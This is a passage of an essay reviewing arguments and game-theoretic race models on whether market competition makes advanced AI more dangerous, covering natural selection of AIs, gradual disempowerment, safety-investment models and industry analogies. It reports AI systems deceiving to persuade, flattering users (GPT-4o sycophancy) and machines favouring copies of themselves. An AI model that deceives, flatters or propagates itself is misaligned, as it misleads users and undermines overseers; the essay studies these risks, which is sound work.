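Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, set out the general theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how successfully traits spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy those that perform well. Hendrycks argues that the systems that spread most may be those that deceive people or gain power, if this helps them or their owners compete. Lovely quotes him making the similar point that developers' good intentions do not matter much under intense competition.

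The main objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing which animals had puppies, and developers have even more control because they can retrain a system that misbehaves. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and a deceptive AI system might look obedient. In October 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that the models became more deceptive as they became more persuasive. The Language Log post *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects their result to Alexander's essay and argues that the same evolutionary forces act on people and AI agents. The experiment is evidence that competition can select for bad behaviour, but its developers were not trying to select against that behaviour.

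The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes apply the idea to production. In their model, firms use AI to automate work, including making more AI. A machine that skews production in favour of machines like itself can then displace one that serves its owner efficiently. As an illustration, suppose a machine arranges for two copies of itself when one would be enough, and each copy does the same. After ten generations it has 1,024 descendants, while a machine that arranges for only one copy has one.

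But the extra machines cost money, so a firm that noticed the waste could switch to honest ones and undercut its rivals. Competition would help in this case. The threat Ely and Szentes describe is therefore most serious when buyers cannot tell the two kinds of machine apart. A state factory would face the same problem, and might take longer to notice because it could not go bankrupt.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, governments lose much less by neglecting them. Each change may look reasonable by itself, and no AI system has to rebel. Amodei similarly says that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. In Lovely's article, the researcher Ajeya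 Cotra says that a perfectly efficient market economy would end up without people, because people are "very inefficient creatures for making money".

Critics can reply that if AI systems obey their owners, humanity has not lost control to machines, even if a few owners hold all the power and the result is disastrous for everyone else. Citizens could also use their own AI systems to spot the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger where owners compete, because an owner who often overrules a profitable system may fall behind one who does not. It is weaker where governments can enforce a common rule or owners are secure enough to accept lower profits.

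None of this requires capitalism, because armies also gain from making decisions faster. But selection probably works more quickly in a market, since companies fail all the time, while a state can survive for decades with inefficient ministries. *Book Notes* quotes Alexander comparing capitalism to evolution because companies that customers like expand and the others go bankrupt.

### What happened without a market

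When Lovely posted about his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, one reader agreed that competition makes AI safety harder but denied that this was unique to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 the country spent a larger share of its economy on research and development than the United States, Japan or West Germany. The reader added that the Soviet Union seemed no better at handling dangerous technology safely, and mentioned Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl.

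In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started work without replacing it.

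Nobody at the laboratory was trying to make a profit, so the leak is good evidence that military rivalry can lead to carelessness without capitalism. The United States had largely dropped out of the rivalry by renouncing biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them had been in force since 1975. The Soviet programme grew anyway, partly because Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too and so believed the rivalry was continuing.

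Chernobyl fits the rivalry argument less well, because the reactor that exploded there in April 1986 was producing electricity for the surrounding region. Tests in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but three years later the fault had not been fixed and the operating instructions did not warn staff about it. On the day before the accident, the regional electricity controller asked the plant to delay a planned shutdown because people needed the power, so a night shift that had not prepared for the safety test ran it. Pressure to produce and official secrecy were enough to cause a disaster at a plant that had no shareholders and was not racing a rival.

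Market economies had serious accidents in the same period. In March 1979, part of the core of a privately owned reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but a containment building of a kind Chernobyl lacked kept in most of the radioactive material. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. A handful of accidents under both systems cannot show which is safer, and none of these came close to threatening humanity, but they do rule out the idea that abolishing profit would remove the danger.

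The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows that a large state project can continue after the race that justified it is over. This is a further problem for anyone who blames only rivalry. The project's scientists had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for that reason.

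China does not give either side a clear example of AI development without capitalism. The forum reader described its AI industry as following state priorities such as security and economic growth, but China also has markets, and some of its leading AI developers are private companies, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

Lovely replied that he had been describing the world as it is, and had not claimed to know what would happen under a completely different system. The philosopher David Chalmers had also told him that socialist societies would feel strong pressure to build AGI. But Lovely thought it revealing that the leading labs were all corporations. A company can greatly increase its profits by replacing workers, while a government has to consider whether mass unemployment would make it unpopular or unstable. He also expected governments to be more willing to pay to prevent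 a catastrophe. The Soviet cases suggest that this depends on the government, since one that can hide an accident avoids much of the blame.

### What private capital adds

The clearest effect of private investment is to speed up AI development. Another participant in the forum discussion argued that capitalism is likely to advance AI faster because AI needs huge amounts of computer hardware, and capitalism rewards people for owning productive equipment. A central planner could spend 20% of national income on computers but would not personally receive the returns. Lovely reports that corporate investment in AI exceeded $600 billion between 2020 and 2022, and that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. The history of computing partly supports the argument. The Soviet Union competed successfully in rockets and nuclear weapons but fell behind in computers and ended up copying designs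 from the American company IBM.

Markets also allow more people to start a dangerous project. Lovely describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which a group suffers because its least cautious member acts alone. He writes that plenty of people have concluded that AI might cause human extinction, and that those who went on to start AI companies were the ones with the most ambition and the least fear of risk. If each of ten founders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a project is safe enough to start, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If a single government agency with the same error rate made the decision, the chance would be 10%. Several rival governments would bring back part of the problem, and a badly run agency could be much more likely to make a mistake than a careful company.

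Investors can also make it harder for a developer to stop. OpenAI gave its non-profit board a legal duty to humanity, partly to protect the company from pressure to make a profit. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, most of whom threatened to accept, and Altman returned within a week. Lovely notes that the dispute had put at risk a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. According to the reporting he cites, the board acted because it did not trust Altman, so this was not a direct test of whether investors would overrule a safety decision. But it shows that a board's formal powers may have little effect when staff and investors can take their skills and money elsewhere.

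Companies are also constantly tempted to save money. Amodei says that Anthropic runs extra filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, and that for some models the filters account for close to 5% of running costs. He worries that companies will remove such filters to save money, as the fish farmers did. A military laboratory with a fixed budget might do the same, but it would not be losing customers to a cheaper rival.

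A profitable industry can influence the governments that are supposed to regulate it. Amodei points out that data centres account for a substantial part of American economic growth, which gives politicians a reason to protect AI companies and the companies a reason not to criticise politicians. State ownership would not necessarily be better, because the government would be regulating itself and any fine would come out of its own funds. The Soviet government, for example, owned the reactors at Chernobyl and also employed the people who inspected them.

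The forum reader who defended capitalism accepted that it probably speeds up AI, but did not think the effect was large enough to make capitalism the main cause of existential risk. Neither he nor Lovely estimated how much later advanced AI would arrive without private investment. Even a few years' delay could matter a great deal if safety researchers used the time well, as they do in Gan's model.

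## How the race models were refined, 2018 to 2023

Whether a delay makes AI safer depends on what rivals do with the extra time. The 2013 race model cannot address that question, because its teams set their precautions once and learn nothing afterwards. It also assumes that the highest score always wins, and it leaves out the price of equipment. Four papers from 2019 to 2023, three of them co-written by the political scientist Robert Trager, made different assumptions and overturned some of the 2013 conclusions.

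### Careless developers and their imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Each race lasts many rounds. Developers earn some income from AI products in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose their winnings. A third kind starts out safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

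Suppose the race is short, so that the prize matters far more than the income along the way, and *s* is 1.5. Developers compare their average earnings per round, so an unsafe developer that finishes in two-thirds of the time gets 1.5 times as much from the same prize. If the prize is worth 100 a round to a safe developer and the chance of disaster is 60%, the average results are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
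|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers would earn 50 each if all were safe and only 30 if all were unsafe, but an unsafe developer does better than a safe one against either kind of rival, so others copy it.

The dilemma exists only for some values of *p*. Two unsafe developers earn 75 × (1 − *p*) each, which is less than 50 when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. At the other end, safety spreads once a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against an even mix of rivals. That requires 50 + 0 to exceed 150 × (1 − *p*) + 75 × (1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 78%. The general condition for safety to be better for all developers while unsafe behaviour spreads is:

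1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Above 67%, near the top of this range, the problem becomes one of trust. A developer facing a safe rival earns more by staying safe, but a safe developer gets nothing if its rival turns out to be unsafe. With five developers in each race, the upper limit of the range rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

The range is so wide mainly because any advantage in speed guarantees victory. If unsafe developers were only 1% faster, the dilemma would still arise at every disaster probability from 1% to 67%. The range is also wide because a safe developer gets no prize when its faster rival suffers a disaster. If the safe developer could continue and win the prize, the upper limit at a speed advantage of 1.5 would fall from 78% to about 54%.

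When the probability of disaster is below 33%, Han and colleagues argue that rules against unsafe development would reduce social welfare, by which they mean the average earnings of developers. At 30%, for instance, unsafe developers earn 52.5 each and safe ones 50. The limits stay the same in a version of the model where a disaster also wipes out the safe rival's earnings, because a safe developer that loses a short race has almost no earnings left to lose. Neither version includes anyone outside the race. That may be reasonable when the disaster is a failed product, but nobody outside the race would accept a 30% chance of extinction so that AI could arrive in two-thirds of the time.

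In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer has a 50% chance each round of being caught and losing that round's sales. With a 20% chance of disaster, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 0.96 and 1.2 respectively. Safety is the better choice whatever the rival does, so it spreads, even though both developers would earn more if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking. The result also shows that a good chance of detection can make safety the better choice when the final prize is far off.

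### Leaders and laggards who can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can come to understand the technology better over time, whereas Han and colleagues' developers can only choose to be fast or careful. In each period, a state may or may not make progress. It then decides whether to wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to bring a lasting advantage over the rival, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. Waiting is therefore valuable, but it gives the other state a chance to go first.

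In the 2013 model with full information, a narrow gap between the top two teams is more dangerous than a wide one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that closing the gap can raise or lower the risk, depending on how hostile the two states are and how capable the trailing one is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, that state holds back until it catches up, and the risk then rises. If they are more hostile and the trailing state is still capable, it gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the state can get the same performance from technology it understands better. The leader may also become less careful while it is ahead, hoping to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

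*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a laboratory race, where participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

Stafford and colleagues' main results still hold with more than two states, and when a disaster harms mostly the state that causes it. But patience is beneficial in the basic model partly because complete safety is possible and states gain knowledge at a fixed rate without spending anything. The results were similar in a version where some danger remains even at the highest level of knowledge. The model does not cover a race in which states could speed up their research by spending more.

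### When a safety advance does not lower the risk

Drivers with seat belts may drive a little faster, which offsets some of the protection. Economists call this risk compensation. Rivalry can make it stronger, because whoever accepts the extra risk also gains on a competitor.

In this example with invented numbers, two rivals each value winning at 100, losing to the other at 50 and a disaster at 0. Each can use a modest AI system or a powerful one. Two systems of the same kind are equally likely to win, but a powerful system beats a modest one 80% of the time. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and the chance is 2% if that system is modest and 25% if it is powerful.

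If both rivals use modest systems, each has an expected payoff of 73.5. A rival that switched alone to the powerful system would expect 69.8, so neither switches. If researchers then cut the powerful system's risk from 25% to 12%, the expected payoff from switching alone rises to 80.2. Both rivals therefore switch, and each ends up with 66. The total risk rises from 2% to 12%, even though the powerful system is about half as dangerous as before.

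The same discovery is much more useful in a more hostile race. If each rival considers losing as bad as a disaster, both use the powerful system from the start, because being the only one to switch to it is worth 60, while staying with modest systems is worth only 49. Cutting the powerful system's risk then lowers the total risk from 25% to 12%.

A safety advance can therefore fail when rivals have been avoiding the most powerful systems as too dangerous, and the advance makes those systems tempting while leaving them less safe than the ones already in use. It works best when rivals are already taking as much risk as they can. In the example, a bigger breakthrough that brought the powerful system's risk below 2% would also avoid the problem.

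Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety breakthrough would raise total risk in practice. Its *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model by Trager and several of the same researchers, in which companies respond to a breakthrough by building more capable systems until the safety benefit is gone. Total risk rises in that model only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and one particular rule determines the winner. Stafford and colleagues' model and the invented example may exaggerate the effect because they include only a few versions of the technology, so a small change can cause a sudden jump in risk. A more realistic worry is that a safety advance will achieve less than its inventors expect.

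Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do better to withhold a partial safety advance from rival powers until it can make the most powerful systems much safer, or to work on weaker systems that states could use in their place. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, expect states to gain from spreading solutions to alignment. The two views are compatible if the solution is nearly complete, but a partial one might encourage a cautious rival to take a risk.

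### When public knowledge lowers the risk

The 2013 model gave some support to secrecy, but in that model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the model, limited it to two states and let luck affect the result. A state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, and its chance of winning is:

1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, the lead is the state's score minus its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

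Emery-Xu and colleagues worked through a case with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. In this case, the race is safer if both states' capabilities are public when *m* is below about 6, and safer if each state knows only its own when *m* is higher. A race with an *m* of 6 is already quite decisive, since a state that drops all its precautions would beat an equally capable and completely careful rival 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% when *m* is 1.

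As in the 2013 model, states can be more careful when they learn they are far apart, but they cut precautions when they learn they are close. Luck weakens the second effect. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when *m* is 20. When *m* is 1 and luck matters more, the chance rises only to 52%, a gain that hardly justifies the added danger.

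When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind. Their behaviour changes more slowly as luck increases, so private races remain risky at levels of *m* where public ones are already much safer. At the other extreme, where the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49% in this example whether capabilities are public or private.

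One of the 2013 results still holds. A race in which no state knows even its own capability is at least as safe as one in which each state knows its own. This result has little practical use, because a government can hardly avoid learning what its own laboratories can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented the rush. But accurate information could also speed up competition, as it did when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed everyone that Soviet engineers had made more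 progress than Washington thought. The United States made its own satellite programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

These cases make the argument more plausible but do not test it. The missile race also depended on a bluff, but states in the model never bluff. They know either a rival's true capability or only the range it might fall in.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important work on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and spending on it soared. If AI research becomes more predictable in the same way, openness that reduced risk early on could increase it later. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that exaggerating how certain progress is may itself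 be dangerous, since states respond to how decisive they believe the race is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply the model to different kinds of government. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, partly because democracies have taken more care to limit casualties in war. In the model, a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because its rival's carelessness puts pressure on it. If the assumption is right, having a democracy in the race makes the race safer, but by less than the democracy's own preferences would suggest.

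### Paying for safety and performance

In the models described so far, developers cannot buy more of any input. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds a market for computing power. Each developer buys as much as it wants and divides it between improving its system's performance and making it safer. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with 60 units of performance beats one with 40 units 60% of the time. In the basic version, either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster.

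Three numbers describe the technology. Spending 1% more computing power on safety raises safety by about *α*%, and spending 1% more on performance raises performance by about *β*%. But each 1% rise in performance also lowers safety by about *θ*%, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if:

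*θ* > *α*/*β*

To see why, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold for *θ* is 1, and cheap chips lead a developer to quadruple the computing power it uses for safety and for performance. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would also double its safety, but the higher performance divides safety by 2 to the power of *θ*. If *θ* is 1, the two effects cancel out.

Jensen and colleagues measure safety as the odds against causing a disaster, so a developer with a safety level of 9 has a 10% chance of causing one. If *θ* is 2, the extra computing power halves the developer's safety to 4.5 and the chance rises to 18%. If *θ* is 0.5, safety rises to about 12.7 and the chance falls to 7%. Expensive chips would therefore lower the risk in the first case and raise it in the second.

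That calculation keeps the division between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues let developers change the division and found the same threshold in every case they tried, though they checked this by computer and did not prove it. They did not estimate *θ* for real AI systems. *θ* could even be negative if only safe systems sell, as may be true of self-driving cars. Improving a product's performance would then also make it easier to make safe.

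*Safety and performance with competing managers*, a plainer guide to the same model, gives an example in which developers respond to cheaper safety by buying more safety and more performance, so they use only part of the saving to compete. When performance becomes cheaper instead, they buy more performance and no more safety. A developer that spent the saving on safety would protect its rival as much as itself, while the rival could spend its own saving on getting ahead.

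Jensen and colleagues also considered what happens if only one developer gets cheap computing power. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as a government wants, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may increase the risk by improving one developer's performance without ending the race. The benefit of a large subsidy depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that gains from better performance even without a rival may use some of its cheap computing power to improve performance instead of safety. The model also leaves out the danger of giving one company or state so much power.

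In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the developer less worried about a disaster was safer than subsidising its more worried rival. The less worried developer cuts safety sharply when it falls behind, and by more than the worried one does under the same pressure. Supporting a careful lab could therefore make the others more reckless, unless the support is large enough that they no longer have a chance of winning.

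### Where the models agree and where they reverse

In all four models, under some conditions, the competitors would be better off if everyone took more care, but none of them gains by doing so alone. By November 2026, Gan was calling this underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism. Three of the papers share an author, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. All four also assume that safety and speed can conflict, though Jensen and colleagues allow for values of *θ* that remove the conflict.

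Hostility has the most consistent effect. In both models that include enmity, more of it never lowers the risk. Other conclusions depend on assumptions that nobody has measured for AI:

| Conclusion | When it holds | When it can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A close race is more dangerous than an unequal one | The trailing state is too weak or not hostile enough to gamble | The trailing state is both hostile and capable |
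| Safer technology lowers total risk | Rivals already use the most powerful version | Rivals have been avoiding that version and the improvement is small |
| Public knowledge of capabilities lowers risk | Luck has a large influence on who wins | Small leads nearly always decide the race |
| Dearer computing power raises safety | *θ* is above *α*/*β* | *θ* is below *α*/*β* |

The predicted effect of restricting a rival country's access to chips depends heavily on these assumptions. A strict ban might leave the rival too far behind to keep racing, while a partial ban might leave it capable, hostile and desperate, which is the most dangerous kind of laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. More expensive chips might also make the rival's own systems safer or less safe, depending on *θ*.

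Like the 2013 model, these four would apply equally to companies and states, so they leave open whether capitalism or nationalism makes rivalry more dangerous. The answer depends on how each affects the values in the equations, such as how much a competitor loses by coming second, how likely customers or inspectors are to catch careless work, and how much safety measures slow development.

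## The case that competition increases safety effort, 2019 to 2026

Most of the race models assume that developers must give up speed to gain safety. Defenders of competition reply that safety is often part of what customers are buying. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, and a bank would not knowingly buy software that leaks its customers' details. If AI works the same way, companies that compete harder for customers will also work harder on safety.

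### What customers, courts and regulators punish

Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 of a race to the bottom, but they first explained why companies in most industries have reason to be careful. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or go elsewhere. The people it injures can sue. Regulators can fine the company, and a bad accident may bring in rules that burden the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years therefore has good reason to be cautious even if it cares only about profit. Most other motives, such as employees' wish not to hurt anyone, also encourage caution. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and they worry that describing companies this way may encourage them to act accordingly.

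On this view, competition lowers safety only when the penalties for carelessness are too weak, as in the earlier example, where two firms cut safety until the penalty rose.

Customers are good at punishing failures that happen often. If a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of 100, a business that uses it for 1,000 conversations will see about ten such answers and can change supplier. But if one AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a rival system has a 0.01% chance, even the more dangerous system has a 95% chance of going five years without one. A customer comparing track records would probably see no difference. Experts might learn more by examining the systems directly. But as Askell and colleagues point out, even developers struggle to predict how a neural network will fail, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety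 without meaning to.

Lawsuits are also weak against catastrophes because a company's owners can lose no more than the company. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners' own expected loss is only $1 billion, so they would not spend $2 billion to remove the risk. Insurance does not solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. The owners would die too, and in some models that fear alone makes rivals hold back, but this deterrent does not depend on the courts.

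As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been enormous, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still can. This would help only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophic one.

Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, but they need to understand a difficult technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Governments may then compete to attract them. Customers have power only over a company that needs them. Askell and colleagues consider a company that develops a system for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of its rivals'. Such a company might gain more by using the system than by selling it, and unhappy customers could do little about that.

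### What happened when airlines competed

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, the investor Geoff Ralston uses air travel as evidence that safety and profit go together. He notes that an estimated five billion passengers boarded planes in one year, and that decades of careful work had made an inherently risky activity feel routine. Ralston runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but the safety record he describes is real. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

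In 1978 the United States began to remove its controls on airline fares and routes, which let airlines compete much more freely. Accident rates kept falling, despite critics' fears that airlines would skimp on maintenance, so competition clearly did not ruin safety. But the rates were already falling before 1978, so competition cannot explain the whole decline.

Other evidence is less favorable to competition. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Competition that reduces profits could therefore make some airlines more dangerous even while the industry as a whole becomes safer. In 1988 Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a fatal crash cost the airline's shareholders an average of only about 1% of their shares' value, much less than the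 crash cost society. Pressure from investors alone would not have made flying as safe as it is, and much of the improvement came from the work of government inspectors and crash investigators.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when regulators leave too much of the inspection to the manufacturer. Boeing was hurrying to match a fuel-efficient aircraft from its rival Airbus, and American regulators had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Governments then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion. Boeing had not acted as if it expected such a severe penalty.

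### When alignment sells the product

Besides preventing accidents, AI companies have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because a model that does what people ask is more useful. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 language model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the full-sized version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to build GPT-3. Researchers had developed the method partly to make AI safer, and it became a standard part of making chatbots that people would pay for.

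Safety can also be a product. Ralston compares it to cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion a year and which lets other companies do business online. His fund has backed one company that verifies where an AI system is running and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents. But he accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, and he calls for public investment and international cooperation.

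Customers can also like things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because users complained that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, mentions such withdrawals as a sign of how severe this sycophancy had become. The quick response supports the case for competition, but the cause of the problem does not. OpenAI later explained that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse, and that users in small trials had seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

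### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes mathematically when the pursuit of profit leads companies to spend on safety. It considers one provider that supplies a language model to several firms competing for the same customers, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty, but the provider suffers no direct loss. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

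The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and the firms then bargain with it over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides whether to do extra safety training. Finally, the firms choose how much to sell.

More safety training means fewer accidents, but each additional example helps less than the one before. If *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot, accidents add *b*/*N*^*β* to the cost of each sale, where *b* and *β* describe how costly accidents are and how quickly training reduces them. A firm keeps adding examples until the last one costs as much as it saves. It therefore chooses:

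*N* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *λ* is the price of an example and *A* is how much the firm's profit rises when its costs fall. Competition affects the firm's choice only through *A*.

For example, two firms might sell products that are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). When one firm cuts its costs by making its chatbot safer, it can sell more, partly at the other's expense. For every $100 it gains, its rival loses $25. With five firms, the four rivals lose $57 between them. Independent firms ignore their rivals' losses, so they spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. A single owner of all the firms would count those losses and do less safety training.

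The table applies Tsoy's equations to different numbers of firms, assuming that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents and that the provider does little training. It sets the level that two competing firms would choose at 100. Tsoy assumes at least two firms, but the equations also work for one.

| Firms | Safety level each firm chooses | Best for industry profit | Best for profits and customers combined |
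|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 133 |
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Competing firms choose more safety than would maximise the industry's profits, as Tsoy says. But the table shows that each firm chooses less safety in its own training as more rivals join, because it sells less and has less to gain from cutting its costs. A monopoly would choose the most. The last column leaves out any harm to customers that the firms don't pay for, so the best level for society could be higher.

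The provider, by contrast, has more reason to invest when it has more customers, because its training helps every firm at once. With enough customers, it may train the model so thoroughly that the firms do no training of their own, and from then on each new firm makes the chatbots safer. But the provider negotiates its fees after it has paid for the training, and it recovers only part of what the training is worth to the firms. Suppose that part is half, and that the provider needs four times as much data to make its training twice as effective. If the firms still do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, and the firms make up the difference at greater expense. If the firms have stopped training, the provider's underinvestment can leave customers with a less safe chatbot.

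Making the provider legally responsible for accidents does not necessarily increase safety. If a regulator only moves some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody changes how much they spend on safety. New penalties usually increase safety, as does a minimum standard above what companies would choose anyway. If the rules are too strict, however, the provider may leave the market.

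Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers lesser errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer with more training data. Safety training never delays a product or makes it less useful, and nobody gains by being first, so the model lacks the conflict at the centre of the race models. The competitors in the model are travel agencies rather than frontier labs. Tsoy considers adding rival AI providers and concludes that they would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. The paper therefore gives good reason to expect that companies using AI will try to prevent embarrassing mistakes, but no reason to expect that rivalry between OpenAI and Google makes either of them more careful about extinction.

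### Can one careful company lead the others?

Anthropic has popularised a different argument, the race to the top. If one lab shows that it can take precautions and still build leading products, then customers, regulators and job seekers may start to expect the same of its rivals. This only works if the careful lab is successful, since rivals don't have to copy a lab that is falling behind.

Safety frameworks are the usual example. These are documents in which a company sets out the tests and protections it will require as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, which is slow if companies are competing on safety. Meta released several versions of Llama in the meantime.

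Meta may not have been following Anthropic. It was one of 16 companies that promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, just before the summit began. Adler concludes that a race to the top can help, but that someone also has to raise the minimum standard for companies that do not want to join. A published framework can also be weak, and The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticizes companies for writing the standards by which others judge them.

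Gleave argues that with leading developers now in several countries, people are only as safe as the least safe model. This slightly overstates the problem, because careful labs can still lower the total risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 23%. If four of them follow a careful leader and reduce their risk to 1% each, the total falls to 9%, though nothing those four do could bring it below 5%. Gleave proposes developing safety techniques so effective that they give companies a competitive advantage. The careless lab would then adopt them for its own benefit, as labs did with training on human ratings.

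### Falling misalignment scores

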